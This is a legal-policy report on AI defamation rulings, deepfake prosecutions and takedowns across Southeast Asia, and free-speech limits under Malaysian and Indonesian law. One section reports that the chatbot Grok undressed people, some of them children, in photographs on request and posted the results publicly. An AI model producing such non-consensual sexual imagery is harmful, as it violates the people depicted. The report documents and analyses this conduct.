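PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that the publishers lost on two statements. One, that they worked with a debt collector, was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the other appeared in neither overview. The court treated some of the remaining statements as opinion based on an invented connection, and it gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction.

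The German ruling against Google is narrow. It is a preliminary injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and the court awarded no damages. Each repetition can cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers had complained twice before suing, and the court did not decide whether Google would have had a duty to check without those complaints. Security Management (2026) reported that Google said it would appeal.

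German courts are also less united than some commentators suggest. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees convergence between Munich and rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But the Frankfurt claimant lost because the overview was not false, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a contrary Berlin decision of 1 June. The Berlin court held that users understand AI summaries as summaries of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible, though there is some tension between them. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

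### A claim in Southeast Asia

No Southeast Asian court appears to have ruled on a defamation claim over an AI system's own output. If the chairwoman sued in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore, *Walters* would give the AI company limited help, because two of the judge's three reasons depend on American law. A claimant in Malaysia or Singapore does not have to prove negligence or recklessness, and the court presumes damage from a libel. Neither country has adopted England's 2013 rule requiring proof of serious harm to reputation.

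The remaining reason, which concerns meaning, would also be weaker. Under the English cases, the test is what an ordinary reader would understand by the words, not whether the actual reader believed them. In 1940 the English Court of Appeal upheld an award to a boxer's wife over an article describing another woman as his wife, although her own witnesses had known this was false. In a court following these cases, Riehl's disbelief would probably have reduced the damages without ending the claim.

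The main dispute would be over publication. The company would say that it supplied a tool and that the customer produced the answer by typing the question. The chairwoman would rely on the reasoning in the Munich case. She could also rely on section 114A of Malaysia's Evidence Act 1950, which presumes that anyone who hosts, administers or facilitates a publication has published it, unless they prove otherwise. The Federal Court relied on that section in 2021 when it held the news site Malaysiakini responsible for its readers' comments. In Singapore, the Electronic Transactions Act 2010 protects network service providers from liability for third-party material, but an answer that exists on no other website is hard to describe as third-party material.

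She would need evidence that someone else had seen the answer. Her own screenshot would not prove publication to anyone else, because a chatbot may word its reply differently for each user. Wolf River could name customers who had left, but most individuals could not offer similar evidence, and the company that runs the chatbot holds the logs.

A criminal case is much less promising. Indonesia requires a deliberate attack on someone's honour, and a company does not make one when its program makes a mistake. In Malaysia and Singapore, it is enough that the defendant had "reason to believe" the statement would do harm, so a prosecutor might have a case if the company ignored detailed complaints about one answer, but is unlikely to have one before then. A case is easier to bring against a person who copies the chatbot's answer into a public post. That person has published the statement in the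 ordinary way, and believing the chatbot is no defence to a civil claim.

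## How often have Southeast Asian authorities used existing law against deepfakes?

Cheating, forgery and defamation offences cover much of what people do with deepfakes, but police in Southeast Asia have recorded very few such cases. When INTERPOL consulted police forces across the region in 2025, Laos had recorded no synthetic-media cases in the past year, Cambodia had recorded three, and the Philippines had seven among 10,004 cybercrime cases.

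These are cases that police registered, which is an early stage. Police may never find a suspect, prosecutors may decline to charge one, and a court may acquit. Other official figures in the region count complaints from the public or items that platforms removed.

Seven cases in 10,004 is 0.07%. INTERPOL's study also cites an estimate that deepfakes made up 7% of fraud attempts worldwide in 2024, a hundred times that share. The comparison is rough, because cybercrime includes hacking and online libel, and because the estimate comes from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and benefits when customers worry about deepfakes. A better comparison is with Malaysia, which has less than a third of the Philippines' population and whose communications regulator received 3,612 complaints about deepfakes in 2025. That is about five hundred times the Philippine figure, but it counts complaints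 rather than cases, and Malaysians are surely not suffering five hundred times as many deepfakes as Filipinos.

### Why police record so few cases

INTERPOL's main explanation is that police have no separate category for AI offences. An officer who takes a complaint about the bank chairwoman's video will file it as fraud, and one who takes a complaint about a fake nude of a schoolgirl may file it as child abuse. The statistics then don't show that AI was used, even if the officer noticed it. Victims may also not realise that the face or voice was synthetic, and front-desk officers often know too little about the technology to ask.

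Some complaints probably never become cases. Filipinos report deepfakes through the Facebook page of the government's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, and those complaints may not reach the officers who register crimes. Synthetic media became a pressing concern for police in Singapore in 2020, in the Philippines in 2022 and in Cambodia only in 2024, so Cambodia's three cases reflect about a year of police attention.

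Singapore's police do not count deepfake cases, although they have some of the best detection tools in the region, several of them built in-house. In July 2026 Melvin Yong, a member of parliament, asked how many reports of deepfakes impersonating public figures, businesses or government agencies the police had received in two years, and how often they had acted. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' reply, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), the minister, K Shanmugam, said that the police do not track this. Identifying AI-generated content usually takes detailed forensic work, which many investigations do not need and which may not settle the matter.

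That is a sensible way to investigate fraud, since cheating can be proved without showing that software generated the face. The lack of a count is therefore partly a side effect of technology-neutral law, and the low numbers from Laos or the Philippines are not evidence that the old offences have failed.

The low counts are not evidence of success either. A government that does not know how many frauds involve deepfakes cannot tell whether the number is growing, or how often prosecutors drop a deepfake case because an element of the offence is missing. An offence that names AI would at least identify such cases in the records, which is a modest argument for new statutes. But prosecutors would then have to prove that AI was used. If forensic tests are as inconclusive as Mr Shanmugam says, many would keep charging ordinary cheating, and few cases would be recorded under the new offence.

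### Removals in Malaysia

Malaysia publishes much fuller figures. They come from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates telecoms and online content, takes complaints from the public, monitors social media and asks platforms to remove material. Bernama's *Over 11,600 Deepfake Content Taken Down Since 2024* (2026) reported that complaints about deepfakes rose from 917 in 2024 to 3,612 in 2025, and that another 7,967 arrived by 15 June 2026. These nearly 12,500 complaints led to the removal of more than 11,600 items. The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026) reported that removals had reached 13,883 items by the end of October.

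Bernama's *Deepfake Content Targeting Women A Concern, Nearly 7,000 Takedown Requests* (2026) gives the number of removals for 2024, 2025 and the first two months of 2026. If the ministry counted the same things each time, readers can work out the pace of removal from the differences between its totals.

| Period | Items removed | Items per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 817 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3,389 | 9 |
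| January and February 2026 | 2,451 | 41 |
| March to June 2026 | About 4,900 | More than 40 |
| Later, to the end of October 2026 | About 2,300 | Fewer than 20 |

These figures do not measure how many deepfakes Malaysians encountered. The Star's *MCMC takedown requests for harmful online content surge, driven by AI abuse* (2026) reported that the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, attributed the rise in removal requests of all kinds to more active monitoring by MCMC, more people knowing how to complain, and more people using AI to spread harmful content. Only the last reason concerns the amount of harm. The slowdown after June is also ambiguous. Platforms may have started catching more fakes themselves, people may have tired of complaining, or scammers may have moved to private messages, where the regulator sees less.

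Platforms have become much more willing to comply with takedown requests. Bernama's *2,354 Deepfake, 46,966 Fake Content Taken Down Over Three Years Since 2022* (2025) reported that by mid-October 2025 they had removed 77% of the deepfakes that MCMC had asked them to remove since the start of 2022. Free Malaysia Today's *Over 5,400 fake image takedown requests from MCMC since 2022* (2026) reported that the share was 92% three months later. In those three months MCMC made 2,335 new requests and platforms removed 2,601 items, so platforms must have been clearing older requests as well, unless the ministry had changed what it counted.

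Deepfakes are still a small part of the regulator's work. According to Ms Teo's figures in March 2026, gambling accounted for 62% of all its removal requests and scams, including fake accounts and impersonation, for 21%. Astro Awani's *MCMC turunkan 170,633 kandungan dalam talian berkaitan penipuan* reported the removal of 170,633 scam-related items. Scams are one of several groups within the deepfake figures. The Sun reported 439 requests over AI scams between January and mid-August 2025, 363 of them concerning Facebook, and the minister mentioned harassment and bullying separately. Platforms also removed 713 deepfakes of party leaders between January 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to Astro Awani's *713 kandungan deepfake libat pemimpin politik diturunkan*. That is roughly one in twenty of all the deepfakes removed in that time.

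A removal does not establish that anybody broke the law. In its written answer on the 713 items, the ministry said that removals were based on complaints, the platforms' community guidelines and Malaysian law. A platform can therefore take down a video for breaching its own rules, without any official deciding whether the video was cheating, forgery or defamation. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, has stressed the companies' role when critics call MCMC a political tool. Akmal (2026), in *MCMC alat politik?*, quotes him as saying that even a complaint from him would not necessarily lead to a removal.

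For most victims, fast removal is probably the most useful thing the authorities do. But removal leaves the maker free to post again, and it is weak evidence of how well existing offences work, because platforms can remove a video without anyone applying those offences.

### From removal to prosecution

The same report in The Star said that the authorities were investigating 61 cases of AI misuse, about one for every 230 items removed. This ratio overstates the gap between removals and investigations, since one investigation can cover many items. In February 2026, several TikTok accounts used AI-made images and voice to impersonate Khairin-Nisa Ismail, a member of Johor's state executive council, and promoted a fake aid scheme to collect people's personal data. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Scam Impersonates Johor Official on TikTok* (2026) reported that the authorities shut 12 accounts and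 were investigating. All 12 may well belong to one gang, in which case a single investigation could cover them.

The people behind such accounts are difficult to identify, but paid advertisements can leave a trail. The Star's *Fahmi* (2026) reported the minister's explanation that most of the deepfakes his officials examined had no accompanying text, which usually meant that somebody had paid to run them as advertisements. An advertiser has an account and a means of payment, so the platform ought to hold records that an anonymous poster never creates, although swindlers can pay with stolen cards or through other people's accounts. Mr Fahmi concluded that penalties for widespread deepfakes should fall on platforms, not users.

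Even when investigators find a suspect, the case has to pass through the Attorney General's Chambers, and prosecution needs the Public Prosecutor's written consent. Bernama's *MCMC Opens 45 Probes Into Fake News On Social Media* (2026) reported in April that MCMC had opened 45 investigation papers on fake news, not all of it necessarily made with AI. The Chambers could prosecute or offer a compound of up to RM250,000, a sum the suspect pays to settle the matter without a trial. A deepfake case settled this way does not count as a conviction.

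In June the former prime minister Ismail Sabri Yaakob asked in parliament how many cases of AI misuse the communications ministry had acted on. Ms Teo gave figures for complaints and removals, but not for charges or convictions. The government can produce such figures for other content. The Vibes' *MCMC acts against 65 online 3R cases since 2023* (2026) reported that ten of 65 enforcement cases over posts about race, religion and royalty had gone to court. A similar figure for deepfakes would show how many of the 61 investigations reach court.

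### The schoolboy in Kulai

One Malaysian case reached a court quickly. In March and April 2025, fake nude pictures of teenagers and young adults from Foon Yew High School in Kulai, Johor, spread. Pulitzer Center's *Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes how a stranger added victims to a chat group, where they found photographs they had posted years earlier, with the same café in the background but their clothes removed. OECD's *Malaysia Deepfake Incident Spurs Calls for Stricter School Digital Safety* (2025) reported that the pictures showed 38 students, some as young as 12.

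An 18-year-old woman went to the police after finding her face in pornographic images on social media. On 8 April officers arrested a 16-year-old boy on suspicion of selling the images, according to Malay Mail's *Cops nab Johor teen for selling deepfake porn of schoolmates* (2025). Fifteen days later he pleaded guilty in the Kulai magistrate's court to possessing pornographic material on his phone, according to The Vibes' *AI generated pornography* (2025). He was charged under section 292(a) of the Penal Code, which carries up to three years in prison, a fine, or both.

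Section 292 is the obscenity offence Malaysia inherited with the rest of the Indian code. Paragraph (a) punishes people who sell or circulate obscene objects, or who make or possess them for that purpose. Paragraph (a) avoids nearly all the problems intimate deepfakes cause under cheating, forgery and defamation law, because the prosecutor only has to show that the pictures were obscene and that the boy had them to sell or circulate.

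But under obscenity law, in Malaysia as in Japan, the offence does not depend on any wrong done to the girls. The boy would have faced the same charge for selling ordinary pornography made by consenting adults. A boy who made similar deepfakes but kept them to himself would probably escape the charge, because paragraph (a) covers possession only for sale or circulation.

Prosecutors could have used the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017, which carries a heavier penalty of up to thirty years in prison for making sexual images of children. They may have thought that too harsh for a 16-year-old, or preferred a charge he would admit. He pleaded guilty to an offence against public decency, although the people he wronged were 38 students.

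The case also shows how prosecutions disappear from the statistics. The charge does not mention AI, so a search for deepfake offences would miss it. When the offender is a child, Malaysian law also calls the outcome a finding of guilt rather than a conviction. The seller pleaded guilty fifteen days after his arrest, but that did not feel quick to the people in the pictures, and it did nothing about the copies his customers kept. Malaysiakini's *Deepfake child sexual abuse*, its version of the investigation that the Pulitzer Center published, describes the victims' despair and a "winding road to justice".

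### Indonesia's presidential aid scam

Indonesian police have used existing law against a familiar kind of deepfake scam. A video posted on Instagram in November 2024 appeared to show President Prabowo Subianto asking who had not yet received aid from him and what they needed. MyInd's *Indonesian President's deepfake address* (2025) reported that viewers who wanted the money had to contact a WhatsApp number and pay an "administrative fee" starting at about 250,000 rupiah (roughly US$15). The scam deceived people in 20 provinces.

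In January 2025, Indonesia's national police arrested a man they identified by the initials AMA in Central Lampung, Sumatra (Abidin, 2025, *DEEPFAKE MENYEBAR CEPAT, HUKUM BERGERAK LAMBAT*). They arrested a second man in Lampung province the following month. Police accused AMA under Article 35 of the ITE Law, which covers making false electronic data look authentic, and under the fraud article of the criminal code then in force.

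Charging both fraud and the Article 35 offence makes sense. Fraud requires victims who paid, and here they were scattered over 20 provinces and had each lost a small sum, so few would have much reason to give evidence. Article 35 requires no such victim, and the video itself is strong evidence of the offence. Article 35 also carries a maximum sentence three times that of the fraud article, so prosecutors who could prove only that the defendant made the video would still have the more serious charge.

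Abidin opens an argument for deepfake regulation with this arrest, under a title that means "deepfakes spread fast, the law moves slowly". He treats the need for such rules as settled and asks only when Indonesia will act. The arrest is an odd example because police had an offence to accuse AMA of, although they took about two months to find him, which is slow by the standards of social media. A better example would be a fake that police could not fit under any article, or one that a broad article covered when it should not have. The arrest under Article 35 of the student who made a meme of Mr Prabowo is an example of the second kind.

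Police accounts of an arrest give one side of a case and usually get far more news coverage than the verdict. They show that investigators thought existing offences applied, but a court still has to agree. Indonesia's removal figures are vaguer than Malaysia's. According to INTERPOL's study, the Indonesian government said before the 2024 regional elections that it had taken down "probably thousands" of deepfake accounts and items.

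### Vietnam, the Philippines, Thailand and Singapore

Most published records from these four countries concern investigations, warnings and recovered money. Decided cases are hard to trace because a judgment against someone who cheated with a cloned voice outwardly looks like any other judgment for cheating.

In Vietnam's largest case, authorities broke up a ring that had used AI-generated identities to get past banks' checks and laundered an estimated US$39 million in seven months, according to INTERPOL's study. The natural charge is money laundering, since the gang used AI only to get its accounts to work. Prosecutors don't need a deepfake offence for such a case, and any convictions will appear in Vietnam's crime figures as money laundering.

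In April 2024 a fabricated recording, laid over images of the South China Sea, appeared to show Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr directing the armed forces to act against a foreign country. The president's office said publicly that the recording was fake. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025) examines the episode as a crisis in which detection tools were unreliable and officials risked responding too slowly. When another government might believe a false order, a denial within hours is more useful than a conviction, so criminal law should not be the main response. INTERPOL gives no outcomes for the seven cases that Philippine police registered.

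The Thai entries in INTERPOL's study are police warnings. In 2022 police warned the public about "call centre" gangs that made deepfakes from footage of real officers and used them in video calls, so that victims thought the police were calling. In December 2023 they warned that deepfake scams, pornography and disinformation would surge in 2024. Thai fraud law already covers the fake police calls, so the police had an offence to charge. They more likely lacked suspects they could reach, since many such gangs work from across a border.

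Some of Singapore's results would not appear in a table of convictions. In 2025, an employee of a multinational company paid out money after criminals used deepfakes to impersonate its chief executive and its lawyer. The Singapore and Hong Kong police together helped recover more than US$499,000, which the company would probably value more than a conviction. They could do this without identifying the criminals, because banks can freeze a transfer before anyone is arrested.

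School students in Singapore were accused in 2024 of making explicit deepfakes of female classmates, some months before the arrest in Kulai. Cases in schools are harder to track because schools can suspend or expel students whether or not the police charge them, and crime statistics don't include those punishments. When the accused are fifteen, parents and head teachers may prefer school discipline to prosecution. Some victims may too, though others will want a court to rule that what happened to them was a crime.

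### Blocking Grok

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia acted against the chatbot Grok instead of the people using it. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into the social network X. Around the New Year, users discovered that it would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly in reply. Many of the people in the photographs were women, and some were children.

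The Vibes' *MCMC* (2026) reported on 3 January that Malaysia's communications commission would first investigate users of X. The commission regarded making or distributing such images as an offence under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, a general ban on obscene and otherwise harmful online content. It also demanded safeguards from X, but thought the company's replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting bad images.

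Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, both under laws not specific to deepfakes. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems and lets the ministry block those that do not. Malaysia's commission pointed to the offences under the 1998 Act, which also obliges licensed network companies to help prevent crimes on their networks. The commission usually relies on this duty to have websites blocked. Blocking is faster than prosecution. The commission went from a public warning to a block in eight days, without having to identify a single user, prove anyone's intent or persuade a judge.

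The blocks were easy to get round. Internet providers stopped directing people to Grok's own website, but anyone could still reach it by using a virtual private network (VPN) or changing one setting on a phone. Grok's account on X described the Malaysian block as "pretty lightweight". X itself stayed open in both countries, so the chatbot kept answering requests on the network where the pictures had been spreading. People who used Grok's website to summarise documents or write code lost access unless they got round the block.

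In mid-January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia's commission had said on 13 January that it would take legal action against X and xAI, but it was satisfied with the new safeguards and restored access on 23 January, after a twelve-day block. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after about three weeks, on condition that the company kept its promises. The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January, for less than a week.

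This appears to be the quickest success any authority in the region has had with existing law, because a company changed its product. It is unclear how much the blocks contributed to that change. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general both opened investigations in the same week, and xAI had more to lose in either place than in Indonesia or Malaysia. The Southeast Asian governments acted first and may have encouraged the others. Their blocks could not have removed pictures that were already circulating.

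Mr Fahmi continued to rely on existing offences. The Vibes' *Malaysia strengthens online governance, digital infrastructure, and media oversight* (2026) reported that he told parliament on 4 February that people who misused AI for harmful purposes faced enforcement action. Grok was only one of many sources of fakes. Platforms in Malaysia were still removing more than 40 deepfake items a day in the months after xAI changed its software, about as many as in January and February.

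## Have these laws silenced lawful speech?

Authorities in Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam have pursued people for speech that international law protects, using many of the offences that prosecutors would turn to in a deepfake case. Malaysian prosecutors used section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 against a refugee activist for a Facebook post about Covid-19 in a detention centre, before the country's regulator invoked it against people who used Grok to digitally undress women. The activist used no AI, and neither did most of the people whom Southeast Asian police have pursued over speech. It is much harder to say how many people have kept quiet because of such cases.

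### The test for limits on speech

The usual test for restrictions on speech comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state may restrict speech only through a law that people can find and that is precise enough to tell them how to behave. The restriction must serve one of the article's listed aims: protecting other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

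A law against cheating investors with a fake video of a bank's chairwoman is easy to justify. A ban on "offensive" videos is harder to justify, because nobody can tell in advance what will offend someone. A law that sent a cartoonist to prison for twelve years to protect a president's reputation could be clearly worded and have a legitimate aim, but the punishment would be grossly disproportionate.

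The test does not bind Malaysia and Singapore because they are not parties to the Covenant. Their constitutions let parliament restrict speech for listed purposes as it considers "necessary or expedient", which gives judges a weaker standard for reviewing those restrictions. Malaysian judges still apply a similar test of their own, asking whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, and whether it goes no further than necessary. They also regularly cite the Covenant, according to *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision in Heidy Quah* (2026) by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19.

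### Counting what people did not say

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear investigation or punishment. Withheld speech leaves no record, so researchers have to infer the effect from indirect evidence.

Case counts are the easiest evidence to find, but they are easy to misread because prosecutions can fall either when the police become more tolerant or when critics go quiet. Outcomes help a little. If the police investigate many people and courts convict few, the investigations themselves may deter speech, since an innocent suspect can still lose his phone and savings and spend a year worrying. But a low conviction rate may also mean that prosecutors are sensibly throwing out weak complaints. It therefore also matters who complains, because an offence used mainly by ministers and large companies is more likely to deter criticism than one used mainly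 by schoolgirls.

In 2020 the polling firm Indikator Politik Indonesia found that about seven in ten Indonesians agreed, at least somewhat, that citizens were increasingly afraid to voice opinions. Respondents were judging other people's mood, not reporting posts they had deleted themselves. Researchers can ask journalists whether they dropped a story and why, but the most frightened may not answer candidly, and the survey would miss those who have left the profession.

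### Heidy Quah's Facebook post

On 5 June 2020, Heidy Quah, founder of the Malaysian charity Refuge for the Refugees, wrote on Facebook that Covid-19 was spreading in an immigration detention centre because of cramped conditions and a lack of precautions. More than a year later, prosecutors charged her under section 233(1)(a).

At the time, the section punished anyone who knowingly sent an online communication that was "obscene, indecent, false, menacing or offensive", with intent to "annoy, abuse, threaten or harass" another person. Prosecutors could combine any description with any intention, and for Quah they chose the mildest pair, offensive with intent to annoy. She faced up to a year in prison and a fine of RM50,000. The Star's *No further changes to section 233 of CMA, says Fahmi* (2026) reported that, according to the prosecution, somebody had read the post at the office that manages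 the detention depots.

In April 2022 the trial court found the charge defective and released Quah without acquitting her, so prosecutors could charge her again. She had already sued to have the words "offensive" and "annoy" declared unconstitutional. The High Court dismissed her claim in 2023, but the Court of Appeal accepted it on 19 August 2025 and struck out both words.

Malaysia's constitution allows limits on speech in the interest of public order, and the government had to justify the section 233 offence on that ground. The Court of Appeal's *Broad Grounds of Judgment* relied on Indian decisions that describe security of the state, public order, and law and order as three nested circles, from smallest to largest. A stabbing normally disturbs only law and order, but it disturbs public order if, say, it sets two communities against each other. Under section 233, a single annoying message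 to one person was enough for a conviction, and the judges could not see how that threatened public order.

The judges were also troubled that truth was no defence. Someone who won a defamation suit by proving their words true could still go to prison for annoying somebody with them. Anyone could start a criminal investigation by telling the police that a post had offended them, and the judges thought the prospect of a charge was enough to deter people from speaking. India's Supreme Court had struck down a similar offence in 2015. The Malaysian court left most of section 233 alone, including the ban on false messages sent to abuse, threaten or harass. It applied its ruling only to future cases.

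The judges also traced the section to a British law of 1884 against "grossly offensive" items in the post. Malaysia's own postal laws kept the word "grossly", but the 1998 Act left it out, for reasons the judges called inexplicable. Parliament restored it with an amendment that took effect on 11 February 2025, too late to affect Quah's case.

### What prosecutors must now show

The government appealed and promised to pause prosecutions under the section in the meantime, as The Star's *Govt gets leave to appeal ruling on Section 233* (2025) reported. On 6 February 2026 the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, unanimously restored both words. It also held that Quah should never have been charged because, as Malay Mail reported, her post consisted of fact and opinion, it was not offensive, and she had no intent to annoy.

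The Federal Court reasoned that the right to free speech does not cover communications meant to harm others, and that Section 233 does not limit the right because it punishes only such communications. ARTICLE 19 objects that a court should first treat all speech as protected, then make the government justify each restriction. ARTICLE 19's position is stronger, because a judge who places a statement outside the right never has to ask whether punishing it was necessary. The constitutional guarantee also does not require speech to be constructive.

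The court did recognise that loose wording had produced bad prosecutions. It responded by reading the section narrowly, so that prosecutors may charge someone over an offensive message only if the sender expressly intended to annoy another user or group of users. *The Intent Test*, by the Malaysian law firm LHAG, explains that the sender's dominant purpose must have been to cause real distress or psychological harm. Prosecutors must prove that purpose from the surrounding circumstances and cannot infer it from the content alone. Someone whose purpose was political debate, education or satire has committed no offence, however offensive the message. The court also directed the Attorney General to issue guidelines for prosecutors.

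Quah's side reads the ruling even more generously. The Malaysian news site Scoop quoted her as saying that a single post was no longer enough, and her lawyer, New Sin Yew, told Malay Mail reporter Lim that the offensive comments must be repeated. That is doubtful, because repetition appears in the court's published summary in an example, about someone who pesters a person and eventually urges her to hurt herself. LHAG does not list repetition among the elements of the offence. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that one vicious deepfake is enough.

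The ruling gives satirists who label their work good protection in Malaysia, unless they joke about race, religion or royalty. The court said that section 233 prohibits messages intended to offend the sensitivities of Malaysia's races, and attacks on the monarchy's constitutional role that are intended to annoy. ARTICLE 19 replies that political argument in Malaysia is often about these subjects.

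The narrower reading may also help some people who deserve less sympathy. Someone who posts the chairwoman's fake confession out of spite still commits the offence, since LHAG counts knowingly false messages meant to cause distress as grossly offensive. But the schoolboy in Kulai was selling his pictures. If the dominant-purpose test also applies to obscene content, as LHAG's reading suggests, his lawyer could argue that he meant to make money, not to distress anyone. The 2025 amendment added an intent to commit an offence of fraud or dishonesty, according to Conventus Law, a legal news service. That covers swindlers but probably not the schoolboy.

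### Investigated, charged and convicted

Critics call section 233 the "Akta Sakit Hati", roughly the Hurt Feelings Act, and ministers have had to publish figures on it several times. Bernama reported the totals since 2009, Malaysiakini's *'Akta Sakit Hati' probes* covered 2018 to 2023, and The Star's *MCMC resolved 560 cases of harmful content in 2025, Senate told* (2026) covered 2025.

| Period | Cases investigated | Taken to court | Share |
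|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to mid-June 2024 | 3,077 | 151 | 5% |
| January 2018 to mid-November 2023 | 876 | 65 | 7% |
| 2025 | 607 | 20 | 3% |
| 2025, race, religion and royalty only | 202 | 13 | 6% |

Of the 151 cases that reached court by mid-2024, 72 concerned obscene content, 48 (about a third) offensive content and 25 false content. The regulator, MCMC, conducted 607 investigations in 2025, about three times the yearly average since 2009.

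When the ministry answered in July 2026, courts had decided 12 of the 20 cases from 2025. They imposed fines totalling RM230,000 and sentenced six people to prison for six to ten months. The regulator issued 119 warning letters and offered to settle 34 cases for a combined RM2.29 million, an average of about RM67,000, which is more than the highest basic fine a court could have imposed under the old law. 47 cases were still open. The remaining 387 or so, nearly two-thirds of the total, ended with no further action.

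An investigation that comes to nothing may still frighten the person investigated and anyone who hears of it. But the figures do not separate critics from people who sent threats or obscene pictures, so it is unclear how many of the 387 had said anything worth protecting. The figures by subject are more informative. Race, religion and royalty accounted for a third of the investigations, but 13 of the 20 court cases and five of the six prison sentences. The Federal Court's protection of political speech is also weakest on these subjects.

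Ministers say the amended section is harder to misuse. In Bernama's *Govt Respects Federal Court's Ruling On 'Offensive' And 'Annoy' Provisions* (2026), the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, pointed to the word "grossly" and to six new explanations of what the section prohibits. In March he told parliament that the government planned no further changes for now, though it would study the judgment with prosecutors and the police. The amendment also doubled the maximum prison term to two years and raised the maximum fine tenfold, to RM500,000. The Centre for Independent Journalism's *Alarm over reinstatement of 'offensive' and 'annoy' in Malaysia's internet law* argues that such penalties need much more precise wording and calls for repeal.

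The centre's examples of people recently investigated include Fahmi Reza, an artist who caricatures politicians. In 2018 a court sentenced him under section 233 to a month in jail and a RM30,000 fine for depicting Najib Razak, then prime minister, as a clown. A higher court later removed the jail term. Under the 2026 ruling he should have a complete defence, because his purpose was plainly political. But a defence at trial does not stop the police from investigating, and may not prevent a charge. *After MCMC's RM25k fine over 'fake news', Amanah Youth leader discharged* (Ghazali, 2026) reported that the regulator dropped a charge against a youth leader from a party in the governing coalition only after fining him RM25,000.

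### A kiss between two Indonesian presidents

Indonesia's Constitutional Court also tried to narrow a broad speech law, though police action soon afterwards suggested that its rulings may have little effect. On 29 April 2025 the court ruled in two cases on the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law). Daniel Tangkilisan, an environmental campaigner who had opposed shrimp farms on the Karimunjawa islands, brought one of them. A district court had sentenced him to seven months in prison for a Facebook comment about "shrimp-brained" people, before a higher court cleared him. In his case, the Constitutional Court limited the defamation offence to individual victims, which also excludes officeholders in their official capacity. In the other case, it ruled that the offence of spreading false news that causes "unrest" requires disorder in the physical world, so an uproar on social media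 is not enough.

About a week later, police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology who had posted an AI-generated picture on X of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. Defamation law was little help to the police, because only the victim can file a complaint and Mr Prabowo's office said he had not. Instead, they accused her of breaching the ITE Law's ban on indecent content, which carries up to six years in prison, and of making false data look authentic under Article 35, which carries up to twelve. Neither offence requires a complaint from the person depicted, and the Constitutional Court's rulings had not changed either of them.

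The picture was a crude joke about two politicians whom many Indonesians thought too close. Protecting their dignity is a legitimate aim, but prison for such a joke is far from necessary, and few people can have mistaken the scene for a news photograph. Amnesty International's Indonesian office called for the student's release. The head of the presidential communication office regretted the picture but suggested that the authorities should guide her, as a young person, rather than punish her. Police released her within a week of the arrest, after she and her parents apologized.

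The ITE Law has often been used against online speech, though the student's case was unusual in involving AI. Amnesty counted at least 332 people charged under the law between January 2019 and May 2022, most of them accused of defamation. SAFEnet, an Indonesian digital rights group, recorded 30 cases of people facing legal action over online expression in 2021, 97 in 2022 and 146 in 2024. Public officials have regularly been among the largest groups of complainants.

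Both organisations count the cases they hear of and consider abusive, so their totals depend on their judgement and on how widely they look. Part of the rise may come from better monitoring. The government says it has narrowed the law twice. In 2021 it told police in guidelines that an opinion, an insult or a statement of fact was not defamation, and an amendment that took effect in January 2024 rewrote the offence. SAFEnet's count for 2024 was still higher than for 2021 or 2022, which suggests that guidelines do little when the police can use another article of the law.

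### Cyberlibel in the Philippines

In the Philippines, people had filed about 3,700 cyberlibel cases by May 2022, according to the justice department's cybercrime office. Prosecutors had taken 1,317 to court and dropped 1,131. Courts had convicted the accused in 12.

Twelve convictions from 3,700 complaints is about a third of one per cent. Some cases were still moving through slow courts, so the final share will be higher. The share is also low because prosecutors rejected a great many complaints, as they should. But the complainant risks little, while the accused needs a lawyer and, once charged, usually has to post bail. A businessman who wants a blogger to stop writing about him may succeed long before a judge hears the case.

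The Philippine Supreme Court took the risk to lawful speech seriously in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), the ruling that confined cyberlibel to a post's original author. The justices struck down liability for aiding or attempting cyberlibel because people who liked or shared a post could not know whether they were committing a crime, and might stop doing so. They also removed the justice department's power to block online material on its own initial view that the material was illegal. But they upheld the offence of cyberlibel and the higher penalty for libel committed online. Chief Justice Maria Lourdes Sereno dissented on the higher penalty because she thought it would deter speech.

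The conviction of Maria Ressa, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, also raises the legality principle. Her news site, Rappler, published an article about a businessman in May 2012, four months before the president signed the cybercrime law. In 2014 Rappler corrected a misspelled word in it. Prosecutors treated the corrected page as a new publication, which they said brought it under the law, and in 2020 a Manila court convicted Ressa and the article's writer. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in 2022. President Rodrigo Duterte's spokesmen said a private citizen had brought the complaint and the government had no part in it. The businessman did file the complaint, but the justice department decided to prosecute.

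The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, had already applied the three-part test to the ordinary Philippine libel offence. In 2011 it found that the Philippines had violated the rights of Alexander Adonis, a radio broadcaster jailed over a report on a congressman's alleged affair. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that judges may impose a fine for online libel instead of prison. That helps people who are convicted, but very few cases end in conviction.

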